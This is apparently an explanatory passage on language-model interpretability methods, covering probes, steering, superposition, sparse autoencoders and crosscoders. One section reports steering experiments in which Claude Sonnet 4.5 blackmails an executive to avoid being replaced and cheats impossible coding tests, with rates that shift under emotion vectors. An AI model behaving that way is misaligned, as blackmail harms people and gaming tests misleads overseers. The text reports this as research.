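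A simpler method needs no fitting at all:

d = average h over frightening passages − average h over the other passages

The dot product of a new state with this difference-of-means direction measures how much fear it contains.

A probe and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose a state has two numbers, c + n and n, where c is 1 for frightening passages and −1 for the rest, and n is unrelated variation that averages zero in both groups. The difference of means is (2, 0). The best probe is proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the variation and leaves c. The probe measures fear more accurately, but the difference of means is the more natural choice for changing a state because it describes how the groups' states differ on average. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used averages instead of probe weights for this reason in *Chain-of-Thought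 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

A successful probe shows that information is available in a hidden state, but the model may not use it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes could read nearly every property of the scene from the hidden states with almost perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention and that had no bearing on the answer. The position of the object in question was harder to read. Probes can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, which weakens any claim based on probes alone.

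### Changing a hidden state

Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by copying all or part of that state from one run of the model into another. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave two language models each question twice, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt asking for only the answer. They saved the hidden states at every token of the reasoning. Then they replaced the hidden state at the last token of the answer-only prompt with a saved state from the same layer, let the remaining layers run, and checked the answer. Since nothing else differed, any change in the answer came from the patched state.

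The correct answer followed from 17% of the saved states in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of these states came from reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. A linear probe could partly predict which states would lead to the correct answer. Given one state that did and one that didn't, the probe ranked the first higher 84% of the time in LLaMA and 80% in Qwen, averaged over 25 tasks.

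Patching can also separate a concept from the word for it. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) patches hidden states between translation prompts. If a state from a Spanish-to-English prompt about a mill is patched into a prompt that asks for French, and the model then outputs "moulin", the state must have carried the concept of a mill and not just the English word.

Steering does not need a second run. The researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction while the model is working:

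h → h + αd

A positive α increases the amount of the concept, and a negative α reduces it. If the output changes as expected, the direction can influence the model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives. However, a large α can push the state outside the range the model normally produces, so the result may not reflect ordinary processing.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a variant that rotates the state towards a direction without changing its length. For each question, they averaged the saved states that had produced the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Rotating the last state of the direct prompt to this direction raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written-out reasoning. The researchers needed the correct answers to build these directions, so 85% does not measure what the model could achieve unaided. When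 they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The effective directions were specific to their questions, and averaging them did not reveal a general direction for solving the task.

### One idea in several forms

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested both conditions for an abstraction together. They wrote examples of 18 reasoning concepts, such as a syllogism or a greatest common divisor, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They then trained probes to identify the concept in one form and tested them on another. At the best layer, the probes' accuracy ranged from 33% in GPT-2 XL to 60% in Mistral-7B, compared with 5.6% for random guessing, so the models represent a concept in partly the same way across forms.

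To test whether the model uses the concept information in its hidden states, Yuan and Su averaged the hidden states for each concept over all the forms and found the ten directions along which these averages varied most. When they patched only the part of the state along these directions between two forms of the same concept, 90–96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Patching the whole state preserved only 44–56%. Deleting the ten directions disrupted the output, so the model seems to use them. The patching result alone would be weak evidence of this, because swapping a part that the model ignores also leaves the output unchanged.

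English shared more with mathematical notation than with code. Patching the whole state from English into mathematical notation preserved 65–73% of the most likely tokens, but patching it into code preserved only 16–22%. Yuan and Su suggest that this is because prose and mathematics both describe reasoning, whereas code gives a procedure for carrying it out.

How many concepts two languages share also depends on the model. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared matching English and Mandarin sentences and found almost no shared concepts in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English text, but more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

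Hidden states still carry surface form after a model forms an abstraction. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, could identify the language throughout Llama 3.2 1B, including in the middle layers, which researchers have often described as language-neutral in multilingual models. They took 400,000 sentences that each existed in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. In the first, middle and last of the model's 16 layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Yuan and Su found that form accounted for more of the overall arrangement of hidden states than concept did, at every depth. Both findings are compatible with abstraction because a vector with thousands of numbers can hold the language along some directions and the meaning along others.

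### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Probes, differences of means and steering all rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. The general form of this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the hypothesis in its current form to a 2022 paper on superposition. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction, while the weak version is that some features are.

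The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week on a circle. Evidence from many concepts, including sentiment and the latitude of places, supports the weak version. But the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

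Lee and colleagues propose a version that can fail. It applies to one model, one layer, one feature f and one collection of texts. The model represents f linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over texts x of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the hidden state for text x, the loss measures the error of the linear reading, and ε is the largest average error the researcher will accept. The model uses the representation if an intervention on it changes the output in the way a change in f should. A model can have a linear representation of f without using it.

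Whether a probe succeeds can depend on how researchers define the feature. In the Othello-playing transformer, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. Training data also matter. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to appear for pairs that often occurred together in the training text.

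The theory also does not fully explain the evidence, because experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which Jiang and colleagues' proofs do not cover. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests of directions in a large commercial model. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers, at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories on 100 topics in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the hidden states over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave one vector per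 emotion. To reduce unrelated variation, they removed from these vectors the main directions along which hidden states varied in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors also responded to situations that did not name an emotion. A message about a daughter's first steps activated the "happy" vector. When a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the two messages differed in only one digit. The main axis of variation among the vectors separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasure was 0.81.

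To measure the model's preferences, the researchers then asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding "blissful" to the hidden states at an activity's tokens raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another would be chosen about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, a vector's original correlation with preference closely predicted how adding it changed the scores (r = 0.85).

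Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a function that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible, but the tests accept a shortcut that would give wrong answers on other lists. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail or the shortcut. The added or subtracted vector was 5% of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer.

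| Change to the hidden states | Blackmail | Coding shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Over seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one example, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of the added desperation.

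Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so the effects do not depend only on whether the emotion is good or bad. They were also not always proportional to the amount added. A little added anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use as a threat.

The emotion vectors generalise across situations and influence behaviour, so they plausibly represent abstract concepts. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a character's lasting emotional state. For example, they can track panic in a user's message and then calm in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect that lasting state. It did well on held-out dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

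Sofroniew and colleagues call the pattern "functional emotions" and say it does not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether the pattern even functions like emotion. It argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and decision speed, whereas the vectors in Claude only adjust the output. It also points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike Claude's consistent vectors. The disagreement is about the word "emotion" and does not affect the steering results.

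### A count that lies on a curve

A linear probe can detect a quantity that does not lie along a single direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters on a page, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. In one example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

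After the first layer, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. But when the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe can still predict the count well from such a curve, just as we can work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height alone.

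Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on predictions only where a line break came next. In the example with 42 characters, the researchers also changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the average state for the true count with the average for another count in just the six dimensions.

A single dimension would represent the counts poorly. To keep 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish on a straight line, the largest would need a very long vector, and normalisation would then remove much of the difference in length. A curve can keep the counts apart while their vectors stay about equally long.

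The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number, an attention head's dot product would multiply them, so for a width of 50 the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near 50. On a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two points, which is highest when they match, as in the network that learned modular addition. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the two curves so that each width lines up with a slightly smaller count. These heads attend most strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output shows how many characters remain. Late in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that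 fit from words that do not.

The character count meets Lee and colleagues' first condition if we allow a modest error. So an accurate linear reading does not show that the model stores a quantity along one line. Steering along the probe's direction could also move a state off the curve.

Other ordered quantities do not always form such neat curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and numerical size in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens. Quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

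### What changes with depth

A common summary is that early layers represent words, middle layers represent abstract meaning and late layers prepare the next token. The emotion study fits this summary well. In early layers, "happy" produced a similar response whether a user was feeling happy or *not* feeling happy. By the late layers, the model had combined the word with its context, and the response in the negated case had fallen almost to zero.

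Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less orderly progression in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to compare texts. They trained a probe at every layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. The probe did well in the first layers, worst around the middle, somewhat better after that, and worse again near the output. Performance on many tasks that depend on meaning also dipped at about 40–60% of the depth, and was usually best in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Shared words influenced the similarity between sentences throughout the network, so a sentence could be closer to one with the same words and a different meaning than to its paraphrase.

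Where the "middle" lies depends on the model and the measurement. In Yuan and Su's experiment, the shared concepts were clearest at layer 8 of 32 in Mistral-7B and at layer 21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for an emotion and its components reached almost 100% accuracy in the middle-to-late layers. Some probes also did well in very early layers, but they worked poorly on later layers and may have picked up something superficial such as sentence length. The character count is an exception to the usual order, since Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this fairly abstract quantity in its first two layers.

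In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) looked for the next word in the hidden state. They trained a map at each layer of eight models to predict the final output from the hidden state, then tracked which directions these maps relied on. The directions changed in three phases, which on average covered the first 20% of the layers, the next 59% and the last 21%. Candidates for the next word appear early. The model's eventual first choice was already the top candidate at 20% of positions at the start of the first phase and at 35% by its end. The candidates are narrowed in the middle phase, and the chosen word takes a form that lines up with the unembedding matrix only in the last phase. In deeper models, most of the extra layers were in the middle phase (about 89% in the Qwen2.5 family and 62% in OLMo2).

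### Why a readable feature may not change the answer

Changing a feature may not affect a model's output, even when the feature is easy to interpret and active on the prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from May. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and examined its features using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into entries from a learned dictionary. Two features looked almost identical. Both responded to text about green, favoured "green" as an output, and were active on the same token in similar layers. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

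The two features had different effects because they influenced different later features. The effective one fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed into features for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. It could also steer the model, but only on a suitable question. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

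They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that activated each feature most, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. The score improved to 0.446 when Opus also saw the words that each feature directly promotes, and to 0.355 when it saw the feature's connections to later features as well. These preliminary results suggest that researchers learn little about what a feature does from the usual kind of label, which describes what activates it.

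A feature can therefore be readable because it records something about the text, even when the layers that produce the answer to this prompt don't use it. Anthropic found the same with features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which usually identifies the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several of these features looked relevant, but only one made the model commit blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. Its connections led to features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for talking about it.

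## How can one vector hold more concepts than it has numbers?

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If every concept needed its own such direction, the model could represent at most 4,096 concepts. Language models seem to need many more. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. London is a tiny part of what such a model can write about.

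A single neuron can also respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages).

A common explanation for both is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a network with few features could also spread each of them over several neurons. Some researchers argued in 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation.

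### Five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in small networks that they trained on artificial data. The input is a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to recover it:

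h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction. The bias b shifts each of these readings up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature by its importance Iᵢ:

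loss = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network always stored only as many features as it had numbers to store them in, keeping the most important ones. Adding the ReLU made the result depend on how often the features were zero. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

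In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. In this example, the features are A, B, C, D and E in order round the circle, every direction has length one, and every active feature has the value one. The dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbouring directions and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for directions two steps apart. The table shows how the network reads feature B, with a bias of −0.31 as a threshold.

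| Active features | Dot product with B | After threshold and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| A | 0.31 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| B and D | 0.19 | 0 |

If only A is active, B has a false reading of 0.31, which the threshold removes. If A and C are both active, the false reading is 0.62, and the threshold removes only half of it. The network can raise the correct reading from 0.69 back to 1 by making its directions about 1.2 times as long and raising the threshold to 0.45, but this also raises the remaining false reading from A and C from 0.31 to 0.45. Elhage and colleagues found lengthened directions in their trained networks.

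A and C add up to (1, 0) + (−0.81, 0.59) = (0.19, 0.59), which is 0.62 times B's direction. A state with A and C fully active is therefore the same vector as a state with B active at 62% strength, so no way of reading the state could tell them apart. The network can only treat the vector as whichever case is more likely.

Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to be active together. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active on 50% of inputs, that figure rises to 81%. When features are rare, the network gains more from storing extra ones than it loses from occasional confusion.

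Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. In the pentagon, each feature's share is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so the five features use exactly two dimensions. When the researchers compressed 400 equally important features into 30 numbers, the shares clustered at a few values, including 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). The researchers suspected that this neat pattern was at least partly specific to the toy model, whose features were independent and equally common, whereas the features of real text are neither.

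Later toy models relaxed one of these assumptions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), some of the 1,000 features appeared more often than others, and the network represented the frequent ones better. For most features, the direction's length was close to either one or zero, meaning the network either stored the feature or ignored it. Changing the weight decay changed the amount of superposition, so the amount depends partly on training choices.

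### Why width helps

Any five directions in two dimensions overlap a good deal, but in a wide model even directions chosen at random are almost at right angles. The typical (root-mean-square) dot product of two random directions of length one in d dimensions is 1/√d. For d = 16,384, the size of the full table of streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this is 1/128, or about 0.008. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of directions that can fit with every overlap below a fixed small value grows exponentially with d.

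Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. Suppose that a model has a million features with random directions in d = 16,384 dimensions, and that k of them are active with the value one. An inactive feature should read zero, but its overlaps with the active features typically produce a false reading of about √(k/d). With 100 active features this is 0.08, and a threshold of 0.5 would almost certainly remove every false reading. With 300 it is 0.14, and about a hundred of the million inactive features would pass the threshold. With 1,000 it is 0.25, and more than 20,000 would pass. How reliably features can be read from a hidden state therefore depends more on how many are active at once than on how many exist. Training can do better than random directions by reducing the overlap between features that often occur together.

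Superposition affects the weights as well as the hidden states. If two features overlap, a weight that passes on one of them also passes on a little of the other, so the weights contain apparent connections that serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to a general account of how a model works.

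### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are sparse, researchers may be able to recover them without knowing in advance what they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes searching for a set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any given hidden state. Mathematicians had studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, since the 1990s.

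A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a large collection of hidden states. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list f, most of whose entries should be zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f has a direction dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec. The rebuilt state ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry's value, plus a constant vector. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the training loss for one state is

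loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the factor |dᵢ|, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny values and very long direction vectors.

The penalty also pulls every active value towards zero, including those that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is only the rebuilding error.

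The pentagon shows a limit that more training cannot remove. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly the right five directions, and the state comes from A and C. The autoencoder can rebuild the state perfectly either with A and C at 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or with B at 0.62, for a penalty of 0.62λ. The loss is lower with B, even though the state came from A and C.

Training does not label the entries with their meanings, and there are millions of them, so another language model labels them afterwards. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe the usual procedure. The labelling model is shown passages that activate the entry strongly, passages that activate it less, and random passages that do not activate it, and it describes what the activating passages have in common. It then uses this description to estimate how active the entry will be on new passages. The description's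 score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because it included all the cases that activated the feature and was penalized little for including others. They warn that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose entries are more specific.

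### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

The method spread quickly after two papers in autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. In the second, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a commercial model.

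In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in text and to pictures of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code, or deception. Adding or removing such features changed the model's output in ways that matched their labels.

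Templeton and colleagues also used the entries to follow short chains of inference. They gave the model the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and measured which entries did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy". Of the top two, one represented wanting to be alone and the other represented sadness. The most active entries were less informative. After excluding those that respond to the start of any text, two of the top three mainly represented the words "be" and "alone".

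A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's hidden states from 40 billion tokens of text. They also reduced the share of wasted entries. About 65% of the entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with only 7% in OpenAI's largest.

### What the dictionaries leave out

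A dictionary rebuilds hidden states only approximately. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its hidden states. To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers replace the real hidden state with the rebuilt one while the model runs. When Gao and colleagues did this with their largest dictionary for GPT-4, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

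The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares how much the model's predictions worsen when the rebuilt state replaces the original with how much they worsen when zeros replace it. Zeros make the predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

The dictionaries also lacked entries for many concepts the model had learned. Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live entries. The rebuilt state can still contain information about a concept that lacks its own entry, because several entries can express the concept together. For example, an entry for large non-capital cities and another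 for New York State would be enough to pick out New York City.

A small rebuilding error, or a high share of explained variance, doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data where they knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. How well this result carries over to language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real hidden states. Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights raise a similar doubt about the labels given to features.

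### Features that split, merge and change between runs

A larger dictionary can split one entry from a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Because of this, there is no obvious dictionary size at which to stop and count the model's features.

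A related problem, absorption, makes entries unreliable as detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an entry for words that start with L. This entry may stay inactive on "lion", and so miss the word, because a separate entry for "lion" already includes the information that it starts with L, and the training loss is lower when one entry is active instead of two.

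In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose tested whether two dictionaries agree if they differ only in their random starting weights. They trained both on the same hidden activity in the same order, paired their entries one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. Even when they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

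Many of the unmatched entries had accurate labels, so any single run misses features that a person could have understood. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space of activations, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. Runs agreed more when the autoencoders used the older sparsity penalty instead of the top-k rule, and when the dictionaries were smaller.

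*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several models and designs, the entries that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to rebuild hidden states and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable entries had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial example, different runs found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions. The same could happen with the circle on which some language models represent the days of the week, because any two perpendicular directions in its plane describe it equally well. Two dictionaries could therefore represent the same plane with entirely different directions. This makes the disagreement between runs less damaging, but a single entry is sometimes the wrong unit to interpret.

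### Tests against simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best tool available for a practical task. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested this on the task of detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained detectors on hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and tested them on new sets of requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful dictionary entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

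An ordinary linear probe did better instead, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single dictionary entry separated even the training examples well. A detector that combined about 20 entries fit those examples but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

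The dictionary had lost some information, which explained part of the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a linear probe given only rebuilt states scored 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned entries. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might do poorly.

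The dictionary did help the team prepare the test. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar successes with simpler methods. After these and other disappointing results, the Google DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploration.

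*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a similar comparison for steering. The benchmark measures how well researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A difference of means computed directly from hidden states scored 84.5, and one computed from dictionary entries scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

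### Where sparse autoencoders are still useful

Defenders of the method reply that these tests gave the alternatives an important advantage, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. A dictionary can find a concept that nobody was looking for, as it did with the question marks. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned probe for predicting a known property and a direct steering vector for controlling a known behaviour. They consider a sparse autoencoder more attractive for discovery, or when researchers want to reuse one set of features for many questions.

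Another reply is that the failures may be specific to current designs. Smith and colleagues point to "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones and seem to have reduced absorption considerably. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also accepts that a future version might be especially useful for understanding or monitoring models, but treats this as a separate claim from current versions being good. That possibility supports continuing the research, but not trusting existing dictionaries.

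Some of the damage is avoidable with care. Replacing a hidden state with its rebuilt version mixes the effect of changing a feature with the effect of everything the dictionary failed to rebuild. Researchers can keep the missing part by changing only what they mean to change:

h′ = h + W_dec (f′ − f)

Here f′ is the list of entries after the edit. If no entry changes, the hidden state stays exactly the same. As with steering, the edited state may fall outside the model's normal range.

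The studies in the 2026 survey use dictionaries in many ways, such as detecting answers that a retrieved document does not support, looking for hidden triggers planted in a model, and removing signs of a text's language in multilingual search so that a query can match a document in another language. Results can depend heavily on the set-up. In one study of sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, an intervention raised the model's score by 37.2 points with one wording of the prompt and by only 3.0 with another.

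### Crosscoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers one layer of one model, so comparing two models would mean matching up two separate dictionaries, which may disagree for no better reason than their random starting weights. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that learns one dictionary for several sets of hidden states at once. The sets can come from different layers, different models or different checkpoints of one model. Let hₘ be the hidden state from source m for a given token. The crosscoder computes one shared list of entries and rebuilds every state from it:

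f = ReLU(Σₘ W_enc,ₘ hₘ + b)

ĥₘ = W_dec,ₘ f + cₘ

Each source has its own encoder and decoder matrices, so one entry can have a different direction in each source. This matters because two models may use different axes. A crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. The loss sums the rebuilding errors for all the sources and penalises each entry in proportion to the total length of its directions.

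Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder, trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model, with 18 separate autoencoders, one for each layer. With the same total number of entries, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss because it did not have to learn the same feature again at every layer, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. Many features persisted through much of the network while their directions gradually changed, so a probe direction from one layer may work poorly at another even if the feature is still there.

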